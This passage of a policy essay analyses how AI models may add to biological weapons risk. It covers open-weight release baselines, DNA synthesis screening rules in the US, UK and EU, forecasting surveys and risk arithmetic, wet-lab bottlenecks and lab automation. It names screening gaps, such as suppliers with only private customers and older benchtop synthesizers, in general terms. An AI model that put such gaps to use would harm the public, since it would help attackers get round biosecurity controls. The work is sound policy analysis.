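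Developers add that each release carries little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already available to download. Wallace and colleagues made this argument for gpt-oss, since on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. They had not given the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what was already available. The argument is sound for a single release, since Kimi K3 would still have been available if Beam had been withheld.

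Comparing a model's risk with that of existing models works less well as a rule for every release, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then used gpt-oss as one of the comparisons to justify releasing a programming model. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and others and judged its contribution immaterial, though Beam had the highest score of the group on the human pathogen test, by a third of a percentage point. If ten releases each added three points, each increase might look immaterial, but the total would be 30. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

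An absolute limit would require developers to withhold a capability even when a competitor had come close to releasing it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a SecureBio test of AI agents on biological tasks, supports a narrower limit, in which developers would keep a few especially risky abilities out of widely available models and offer some of them to verified researchers. Marshall and colleagues favour similar tiered access to sensitive knowledge, but note that people can share or fake credentials, and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intent. Such limits could still affect the next generation of open-weight models, but they come too late for those that have already matched o3 on written biology tests, because nobody can recall the released copies.

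## Controls on synthetic DNA and other materials

Anyone who wants to turn a model's advice into laboratory work still needs biological material, and often has to get it from a company that can refuse to sell. The company can check an order the same way whether the customer planned it with Claude Opus 4, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. The check still works if an AI developer weakens its safeguards or someone steals a model.

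Most of the policy effort concerns synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from sequences that customers send. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and the related molecule RNA) as an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for laws that require DNA suppliers to screen orders. AI companies have an interest in such laws, which put the cost on another industry and take some pressure off their own models. However, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from FAI, a policy group that helped organise the letter, also lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers as signatories, although manufacturers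 would bear the cost.

DNA controls are not completely independent of AI. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a commentary in Hindustan Times, describes an October 2025 study in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers ran the tests only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. Still, somebody has to pay for such updates and make sure that suppliers install them.

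### How suppliers screen orders

When screening an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. People who develop vaccines and diagnostics may need some of the same sequences, so a match doesn't mean that the customer is malicious. Screening therefore depends heavily on how well the supplier can judge the customer.

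Private groups took the first steps toward screening DNA orders after a 2002 experiment showed that gene synthesis could be misused, and they developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now belong to an industry consortium with a common screening protocol. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

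Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across companies, and one in ten got past those that screen, meeting both targets would stop about 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9). But attackers would not choose suppliers at random, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public disclosures to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers are lax. Its remaining target is that legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.

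### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It applies to organisations and researchers that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from approved suppliers. The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days. They take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

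To be approved, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. It must also send orders above a minimum length through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, says the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

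An organisation that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to control how its staff buy DNA. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

The table compares the policy with earlier measures and with a bill that would go further.

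| Measure | Who must comply | How the government checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance, 2023 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | It doesn't | The new policy will supersede the relevant parts |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Mainly through suppliers' own statements | Replaced |
| National policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | NIST tests of screening services and suppliers | In force by stages until October 2027 |
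| Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Rules from the Commerce Department | Not passed |

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the new policy as the first to require federally funded researchers to use approved suppliers. But *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says that the 2024 framework had already made screened purchases a condition of funding. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. The 2024 framework was also due to become stricter in October 2026, by covering sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a listed threat. Less than two weeks beforehand, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard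 Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the stricter standard. The important changes in the new policy are therefore external testing and real penalties.

Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, though he thinks some of the key wording is vague. He also criticizes the policy for covering only researchers with federal funding. He hopes it will push suppliers to screen every customer, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get what they need.

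Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, although there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. The rules on benchtop machines cover new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to take back older machines but doesn't require it. Endy and Esvelt also worried about the workload, because NIST has to write standards and test screening services quickly without assured funding, and biosafety officers at research institutions will have much more to do.

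NTI's main concern is the policy's limited scope. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because running two systems could be awkward, but the policy doesn't require them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost. A future administration could also revise the policy without congressional approval.

S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would close much of this gap. It would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

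Support from manufacturers makes a screening law more likely, but it also carries the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture among the problems that American policy has to avoid. Large suppliers that already screen would benefit from rules that raise their competitors' costs. This risk justifies watching how the government writes the standards, but it is a weak reason to leave screening voluntary.

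### The UK, the EU and international law

The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill, according to a January briefing from the American advocacy group ARI (2026). A Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can amend it first.

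American rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to the American market, without any new treaty. This seems plausible for suppliers that sell to American universities, but companies without such customers would not have this incentive.

Some lawyers argue that governments already have a duty to act. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) concludes that synthetic nucleic acids fall under that convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a United Nations Security Council resolution on weapons proliferation, and that member states should therefore adopt screening. Even if they are right, suppliers will face no penalty until governments write the duty into national law.

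Controls on other biological material also vary, and stricter rules on DNA would not improve how border agents detect it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says American border agents can seize suspect material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. It concludes that past discoveries have depended more on luck than on design.

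### RAND's layered strategy

RAND's August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, recommends using nine measures together. It focuses on attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. In an interview published by RAND (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says that no single measure is "bulletproof", but that together they would make every step toward an attack harder.

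*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Managing information includes protecting some biological data and design tools. Guerra is more concerned about open-source tools than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access, and suggests a tiered system that would give legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive data. This could slow research, particularly for scientists who lack the right affiliation. Guerra also told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so the strategy is largely preparation for later models.

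The chances of getting past each control multiply, as do the chances of completing each step of an attack. If three independent controls each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get past them all. Real controls are less independent. A scientist with a good reputation and a university address would probably pass the customer check at a DNA supplier and also qualify for trusted access to an AI model, so the second control would add little to the first.

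RAND's strategy covers attackers from individuals to groups with state backing, and the same measure will not work equally well against all of them. Refusing an order can stop an individual who depends on commercial suppliers. A state can make its own material in its own laboratories, so other governments have to persuade it that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good. This kind of deterrence is less reliable against an individual who doesn't care about being caught.

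RAND treats public health preparedness as part of deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain if a country can detect an outbreak early and treat people quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, builds a US strategy around the same idea. It is hard to know whether preparedness changes a government's decisions, because successful deterrence leaves no attack to study. But preparedness would also reduce the harm from natural outbreaks and from attacks it failed to deter. Gronvall told *Science* that DNA screening is only one tool among many, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

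### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which belongs mainly to this last kind of defence. The announcement, carried in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will use leading AI models to help the country understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Its first projects will focus on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

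The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has committed another £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The companies set the prices of their own services, so these contributions are not equivalent to the same amount in cash. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also take part. The Lab is part of a £165 million initiative. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the other £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures.

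According to Hindustan Times, the Lab's second objective is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The announcement mentions prevention, but neither of the Lab's first two projects would limit the information users can get from a model or the materials they can buy from a supplier. If the Lab succeeds, it will mainly reduce the number of people an attack harms, and will probably do little to reduce an attacker's chance of carrying one out.

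### How much better planning the controls offset

In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better acquisition plans, but the trial did not test whether suppliers would fill their orders. Someone can learn what they need from a better plan and still lack an institutional affiliation, a record of legitimate work or a convincing reason to buy it. Screening could therefore cancel a good part of the benefit for such people.

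In the invented example from the beginning, better planning and acquisition raised the overall chance of success from 0.001 to 0.0036. To bring it back to 0.001, new controls would have to stop about 72% of the people who would otherwise have obtained what they needed. By coincidence, meeting Sentinel Bio's two numerical targets would stop the same share of dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random. But if half of the would-be attackers already had access to material and never placed an order, the average chance would fall only to 0.0023, still more than twice the starting figure.

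Screening probably most hinders people who have some scientific education but no laboratory job. People with a first degree make up most of the newly capable people in Righetti's estimates, though some work for organisations that can order DNA. For the rest, the customer check may be a more serious obstacle than any that a model could help them overcome.

The American policy reaches this group only indirectly. Its purchasing rules bind researchers with federal funding, most of whom have a legitimate reason to buy DNA, but not individuals spending their own money. Protection against those individuals depends on suppliers choosing to screen all their customers. Many already do, so the current system is useful, but nobody can rely on it to offset better planning until a law covers every supplier. Even the narrower American policy will not be fully in force until more than two years after the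 models of mid-2025 came out.

Screening is least effective against people who already work in a suitable laboratory, like the researcher blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. They can pass a customer check honestly, and some already have the material. Restrictions on these people have to come from their institutions and funders. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying that the American policy of July 2026 rules out some research as too risky and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting on the rest. Such oversight works best on projects that scientists declare. For undeclared work, the eight years of purchase records may help investigators trace material after an attack, and may deter scientists who know this.

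## Risk over time if AI capability stops rising

Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the five cases Anthropic disclosed intensified an existing debate over whether to slow AI progress. If general-purpose AI models stopped improving, governments could finish their screening rules without a stronger model arriving every few months. But the models already in use would remain, and so would the people willing to misuse them.

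Some biological risk would persist, because people attempted biological attacks long before chatbots existed. It is less clear whether the risk added by AI would persist, and whether AI adds much risk of a catastrophe or mainly of small attacks. AI could have permanently raised the chance of an attack that kills a few people while barely changing the chance of a pandemic.

### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

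Let N be the number of attempts in a year and p the chance that each one succeeds, which is the product of the chances at each step. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success that year is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, h is close to N × p. If h stays the same for T years, the chance of at least one success in that time is

1 − (1 − h)^T

In the invented example from the beginning, better planning and acquisition raised p from 0.001 to 0.0036. With five attempts a year, h would rise from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the risk over 20 years would rise from about 10% to about 30%. AI would therefore add roughly 20 percentage points. A plateau would stop better models from raising p further, but it would not bring p back to 0.001.

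### What forecasters estimated

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had particular capabilities, and for some cases in which governments and companies had also adopted safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers, and its last column applies the formula above.

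| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over 20 years if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 6% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 26% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% | 22% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 8% |

The 0.4% and 1.5% figures are sometimes compared, though they belong to different scenarios. Safeguards cut the risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The same proportional cut would lower 1.5% to about 0.5%, but that is an extrapolation, not a survey result. The safeguards included requiring the most capable models to stay closed. Open-weight models have since matched o3 on written biology tests, so it is too late to apply the full set of safeguards to models of that level.

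None of these figures is a forecast of the risk if AI capability plateaus. The experts imagined that the tests took place in early 2026 and then estimated the risk in 2028. Unless they assumed that progress would stop in between, their estimates include some risk from more capable models, which a plateau would rule out.

The 1.5% figure is also a poor guide to what experts believe now. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the median estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. When the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists for the Active Site study, the median was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered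 again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap. A virology score may also have seemed more alarming as a distant possibility than after a model had reached it without any visible rise in attacks. The later survey's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so even the baseline overstates the risk of deliberate attack.

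The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Before the trial's results were known, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Over 20 years, constant yearly risks of 0.005% and 1% add up to total risks of 0.1% and 18%.

### Why a constant yearly risk is an assumption

The forecasts cover one year, and extending them to 20 requires assuming that attempts, skills and defences stay as they were. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5%, the 20-year risk would be about 26%. If it started at 1.5% and fell by 10% a year, the 20-year risk would be about 12%, and if it grew by 5% a year, about 40%.

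The difference between a constant and a falling yearly risk grows over time. At any constant risk above zero, an attack eventually becomes almost certain. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 14%. The lasting danger from AI therefore depends more on whether the yearly risk falls than on its current level.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 3%. The average is 1.5%, which would give a 20-year risk of about 26% if it were the known yearly risk. The 20-year risk is instead about 23%, because the zero case adds nothing however many years pass. Each quiet year would also be weak evidence for the lower figure. After 20 quiet years, the chance that the yearly risk was 3% would have fallen from a half to about a third.

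### From an attack to a catastrophe

Righetti made a yearly estimate of a narrower danger, epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups with an engineered virus. For each type of person, he multiplied the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. He then added the results and multiplied the total by the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic.

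Righetti's central estimate is 0.15% a year without further AI help (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% a year with a hypothetical model that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave overall medians of 0.1% and 0.6% for the same two scenarios. Over 20 years at a constant rate, Righetti's central estimates come to 3% and 18%, and the reviewers' medians to 2% and 11%.

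Righetti assumes that AI would raise the number of attempts as well as the number of capable people. In his scenario, the share of science graduates who would try in a given year doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. This is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable, but there is hardly any evidence to check it against.

The hypothetical model is also more helpful than the 2025 models appear to have been. It would enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and help people write attack plans that an expert panel found satisfactory. Active Site's results are consistent with at most about seven extra successes per hundred novices, and every plan in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial contained critical failures. The 1.0% estimate therefore probably overstates the yearly risk if capability had stopped rising in mid-2025, although graduates might do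 better than Active Site's participants. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the late-2026 models.

Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%. If one does, his central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The hypothetical AI coach changes neither figure but makes attacks more frequent, which raises the expected toll from about 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. These are averages over many years with no deaths and a few with a great many. Adding AI help with discovering new viruses raises the expected toll to 50,000. That capability remains hypothetical for human disease, as Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers had made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI.

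Toxins don't spread from person to person, so an attack with one could kill people without coming anywhere near the 100,000 deaths in the survey question. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by *The Guardian*, describes an alleged plot in India in 2025. Police investigated whether a doctor and others had used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make a toxin, but it isn't clear whether the answers helped them.

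A group that expects more small attacks than another group doesn't necessarily expect more large ones. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

Surveys that cover more than biological weapons can give much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that "weapons & cyberattacks" had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, even with practical precautions, or at least 2% a year if the risk is spread evenly. This figure is weak evidence about biological weapons, because the category includes every kind of weapon as well as cyberattacks, and $100 billion in losses counts as a catastrophe even if nobody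 dies.

### What would keep changing during a plateau

| Change | What it mainly affects | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of models | How many would-be attackers get help | Up |
| Better tools built on the same models | Planning and troubleshooting | Up |
| More skilled users | How much of a model's ability people can use | Up, to a limit |
| Laboratory automation and contract laboratories | Hands-on work | Up, unless operators check what the work is for |
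| Cheaper and more accessible DNA synthesis | Acquisition | Up, unless screening keeps pace |
| More people with biological training | How many people are capable | Up slightly |
| Screening, oversight and model safeguards | Access to help and materials | Down |
| Disease detection, vaccines and treatments | Deaths per attack | Down |

Most of the changes push the risk up, but counting rows doesn't show which side is stronger.

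The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls over time. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task may need one of the world's best computing clusters at first and run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Developers could keep making models more efficient even if the best ones gained no new abilities. A model that only a few companies can run today might then run on private machines, where no company can monitor its use. Wider access doesn't create the intent to harm anyone, but it gives a larger share of ill-intentioned people a capable model.

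Better tools could also get more out of the same model. Chan and colleagues note that software which lets a model plan, use other programs and act on the results can make a system more capable than the model alone. Users would improve too, since novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored well below the models alone. But both kinds of gain are limited. Someone who already gets a model's best answers has nothing more to learn about using it, and those answers may still be wrong.

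### Robots and other people's laboratories

Automation matters more than most of these changes because it could weaken the wet-lab bottleneck. *ABC-Bench* includes a small experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot to assemble a harmless piece of DNA. The robot succeeded in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the results. Fewer than one in five of Active Site's novices completed the DNA assembly task.

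A human assistant set up the experiment, gave the model the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot, and passed on any error messages until the script ran. The materials had therefore already been chosen, a step where many of the novices went wrong. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Still, the user did not need manual dexterity, and the experiment used no model more capable than those of mid-2025.

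Other systems have automated more of the routine work. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot, directed by AI agents, that kept cells growing about as well as people did by hand. Such equipment is still uncommon outside well-funded laboratories, and someone has to prepare it and fix it when it fails. If the equipment becomes cheap and reliable, the same AI model would help a beginner more each year.

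An attacker might not need to own a robot, because cloud laboratories carry out experiments for remote customers. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that these laboratories are greatly lowering the barriers to experimental work and removing the need for years of hands-on training. It considers fully automated AI-driven research possible within a decade. Staff at a contract laboratory may currently notice that a customer's project makes no sense or looks dangerous. Full automation would remove those staff, so NTI argues that the systems will need built-in safeguards. A cloud laboratory could be harder to misuse than a private bench if it checked its customers and their projects, but it would be much easier to misuse if it ran any job it received.

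Chan and colleagues note that DNA synthesis, once concentrated in specialised facilities, has also become widely accessible. Lower prices would let an inexperienced person afford more failed attempts. They would also make screening a larger share of the cost of each order, increasing the temptation to skip it.

### Why existing help might be enough

The argument that AI's contribution would persist rests on biological advice staying correct over time. In a discussion under *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), one commenter argues that defenders with a small head start can repair every software flaw a given AI model can find. Another replies that there is no similar reason to expect defence to win in biology. People can't patch their bodies as they patch a computer. A correct answer about a failed experiment in 2025 will still be correct in 2045,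 though a vaccine or treatment may have made the resulting weapon less harmful by then.

People with training can get that help too. Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguishes between two risks: diffusion, in which models give more people access to knowledge, and amplification, in which specialised tools extend what capable people can do. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Digi24, says AI in research amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Digi24 also reports that experts consider organisations that already have the necessary resources the more immediate danger. During a plateau, diffusion would continue as models became cheaper, and trained people would keep whatever advantage they already had.

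Sceptics reply that AI can help people without giving them a capability nobody had before. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who has seen nothing in Anthropic's five cases that people could not have achieved without AI. Eloit adds that AI makes the methods accessible to more people and so increases the risk of misuse. Both statements can be true, because the yearly risk depends on how many people can use the methods as well as on whether anyone can.

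If AI capability had stopped rising in mid-2025, AI's contribution to biological weapons risk would probably persist but be small. Open-weight models would keep help with written work available, but the Active Site trial found no clear improvement in laboratory work. Any increase in risk would come mainly from people who can already do the laboratory work but fail at planning, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

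The argument is stronger for a halt in late 2026, because newer models give better advice and Anthropic no longer says that its models are well below the point of meaningfully helping sophisticated users. But after the Active Site results, the median forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected only 7% of novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, as forecasts of AI test scores often have been.

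### Why the wet-lab bottleneck might keep the risk small

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, give the fullest version of the opposing argument. They reviewed the public evidence on two possible dangers: LLMs that help people find information and plan, and specialised AI tools that help design harmful biological products. They argue that neither can cause harm until someone makes such a product in a laboratory and releases it. That takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which better instructions don't supply. They conclude that harm from AI in biology is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

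Peppin and colleagues compare four studies of LLMs, three of which had a comparison group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI ran two of these three with 2023 models. Anthropic reported the third, in which Claude 3 gave a minor benefit, but did not make clear whether the benefit was significant. The fourth study, a student exercise, appeared to show that chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no internet-only group and so couldn't show what the chatbots had added. Peppin and colleagues therefore recommend studying the whole chain from intent to release instead of testing models on biological knowledge alone.

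Their summary of the evidence is now out of date. After Anthropic's trial with Opus 4, the claim that LLMs add little to what the internet provides no longer holds for planning. The claim that novices would struggle in the laboratory has held up better, since most of Active Site's novices failed there.

Even if the chance per person is low, the yearly risk also depends on how many people are capable of an attack. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti puts the number who could engineer a virus today at about 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so the two estimates are compatible.

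Highly trained biologists have rarely attacked anyone, although their number keeps growing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. A 20-year plateau would add almost 200,000 people from one country, before subtracting those who retire. If N for this group stays close to zero, a moderate rise in p matters little.

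The bottleneck argument is the most persuasive of the three for a halt in mid-2025. The trial tested roughly that level of AI, and participants did poorly enough that an assisted novice would need far more skill or luck than most of them had to cause a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for a halt in late 2026, because the reanalysis of the DNA assembly task found that wrong choices, as well as weak technique, caused many of the failures.

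The argument also weakens the longer a plateau lasts. Peppin and colleagues mention AI-directed automated laboratories as another possible route to harm, and knew of no public experiments on it in 2024. The robot experiment in ABC-Bench is a first, partial test, and suggests that part of the barrier depends on the price and availability of equipment. If so, the barrier could be much lower in 2040 than in 2025 without any progress in general-purpose AI. Peppin and colleagues do not claim that the barrier is permanent, and say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases biological risk.

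### Whether defences would catch up

Even if AI's help to attackers lasts, the yearly risk could fall after a plateau, because defenders would be preparing for capabilities that had stopped changing. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. Society can use this time to prepare, and her examples include DNA screening, disease monitoring, faster vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment, though she says she is not a biosecurity expert. She considers using this time well more realistic than restricting access forever, because a fixed capability eventually spreads.

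During a plateau, each improvement in defence against AI-assisted attackers would last, whereas under continued progress the next model would partly cancel it. The forum post argues that biological risk in 2036 would be higher if AI had kept improving than if it had stopped, because AI speeds up biology as a whole and so dangerous knowledge would arrive sooner even if every model refused to help attackers. But a plateau could be safer than continued progress and still be more dangerous than today. Defenders would also go without any vaccines and monitoring that better models might have made possible.

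CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* judges current American measures ill-equipped to prevent AI-enabled biological threats, and defences can also deteriorate. Wain-Hobson quotes Kevin Esvelt's concern about drug and vaccine supplies that depend on raw materials from abroad, and about falling public trust in the institutions that would respond to an outbreak. A commenter under the forum post argues that the United States is less prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19. Extra time helps little if governments let budgets and trust decline, and a long period without an attack could make that more likely.

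Based on the survey's figures, delaying the safeguards would raise the risk. This assumes that the yearly risk is 1.25% and that the full set of safeguards would cut it to 0.4%. The risk over 20 years would then be about 8% if the safeguards took effect at once, about 12% if they took five years, and about 15% if they took ten. Even with a ten-year delay, the risk would be much lower than the 22% expected without safeguards.

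Open-weight models have caught up with mid-2025 capability, so the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available, has largely run out. Defenders would have to rely on controlling materials, watching for outbreaks and treating people quickly, but the AI capability they had to defend against would no longer be rising.

A halt in late 2026 would leave more of the buffer, because the most capable models are still closed and their developers can restrict what the models answer. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there is still time to build layered defences. That time may be short. If open-weight developers continued to trail the leaders by months, they would reach the late-2026 level well before the American DNA policy takes full effect in October 2027. Halting only the leading companies would not prevent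 this, because their competitors would be catching up with abilities that already exist.
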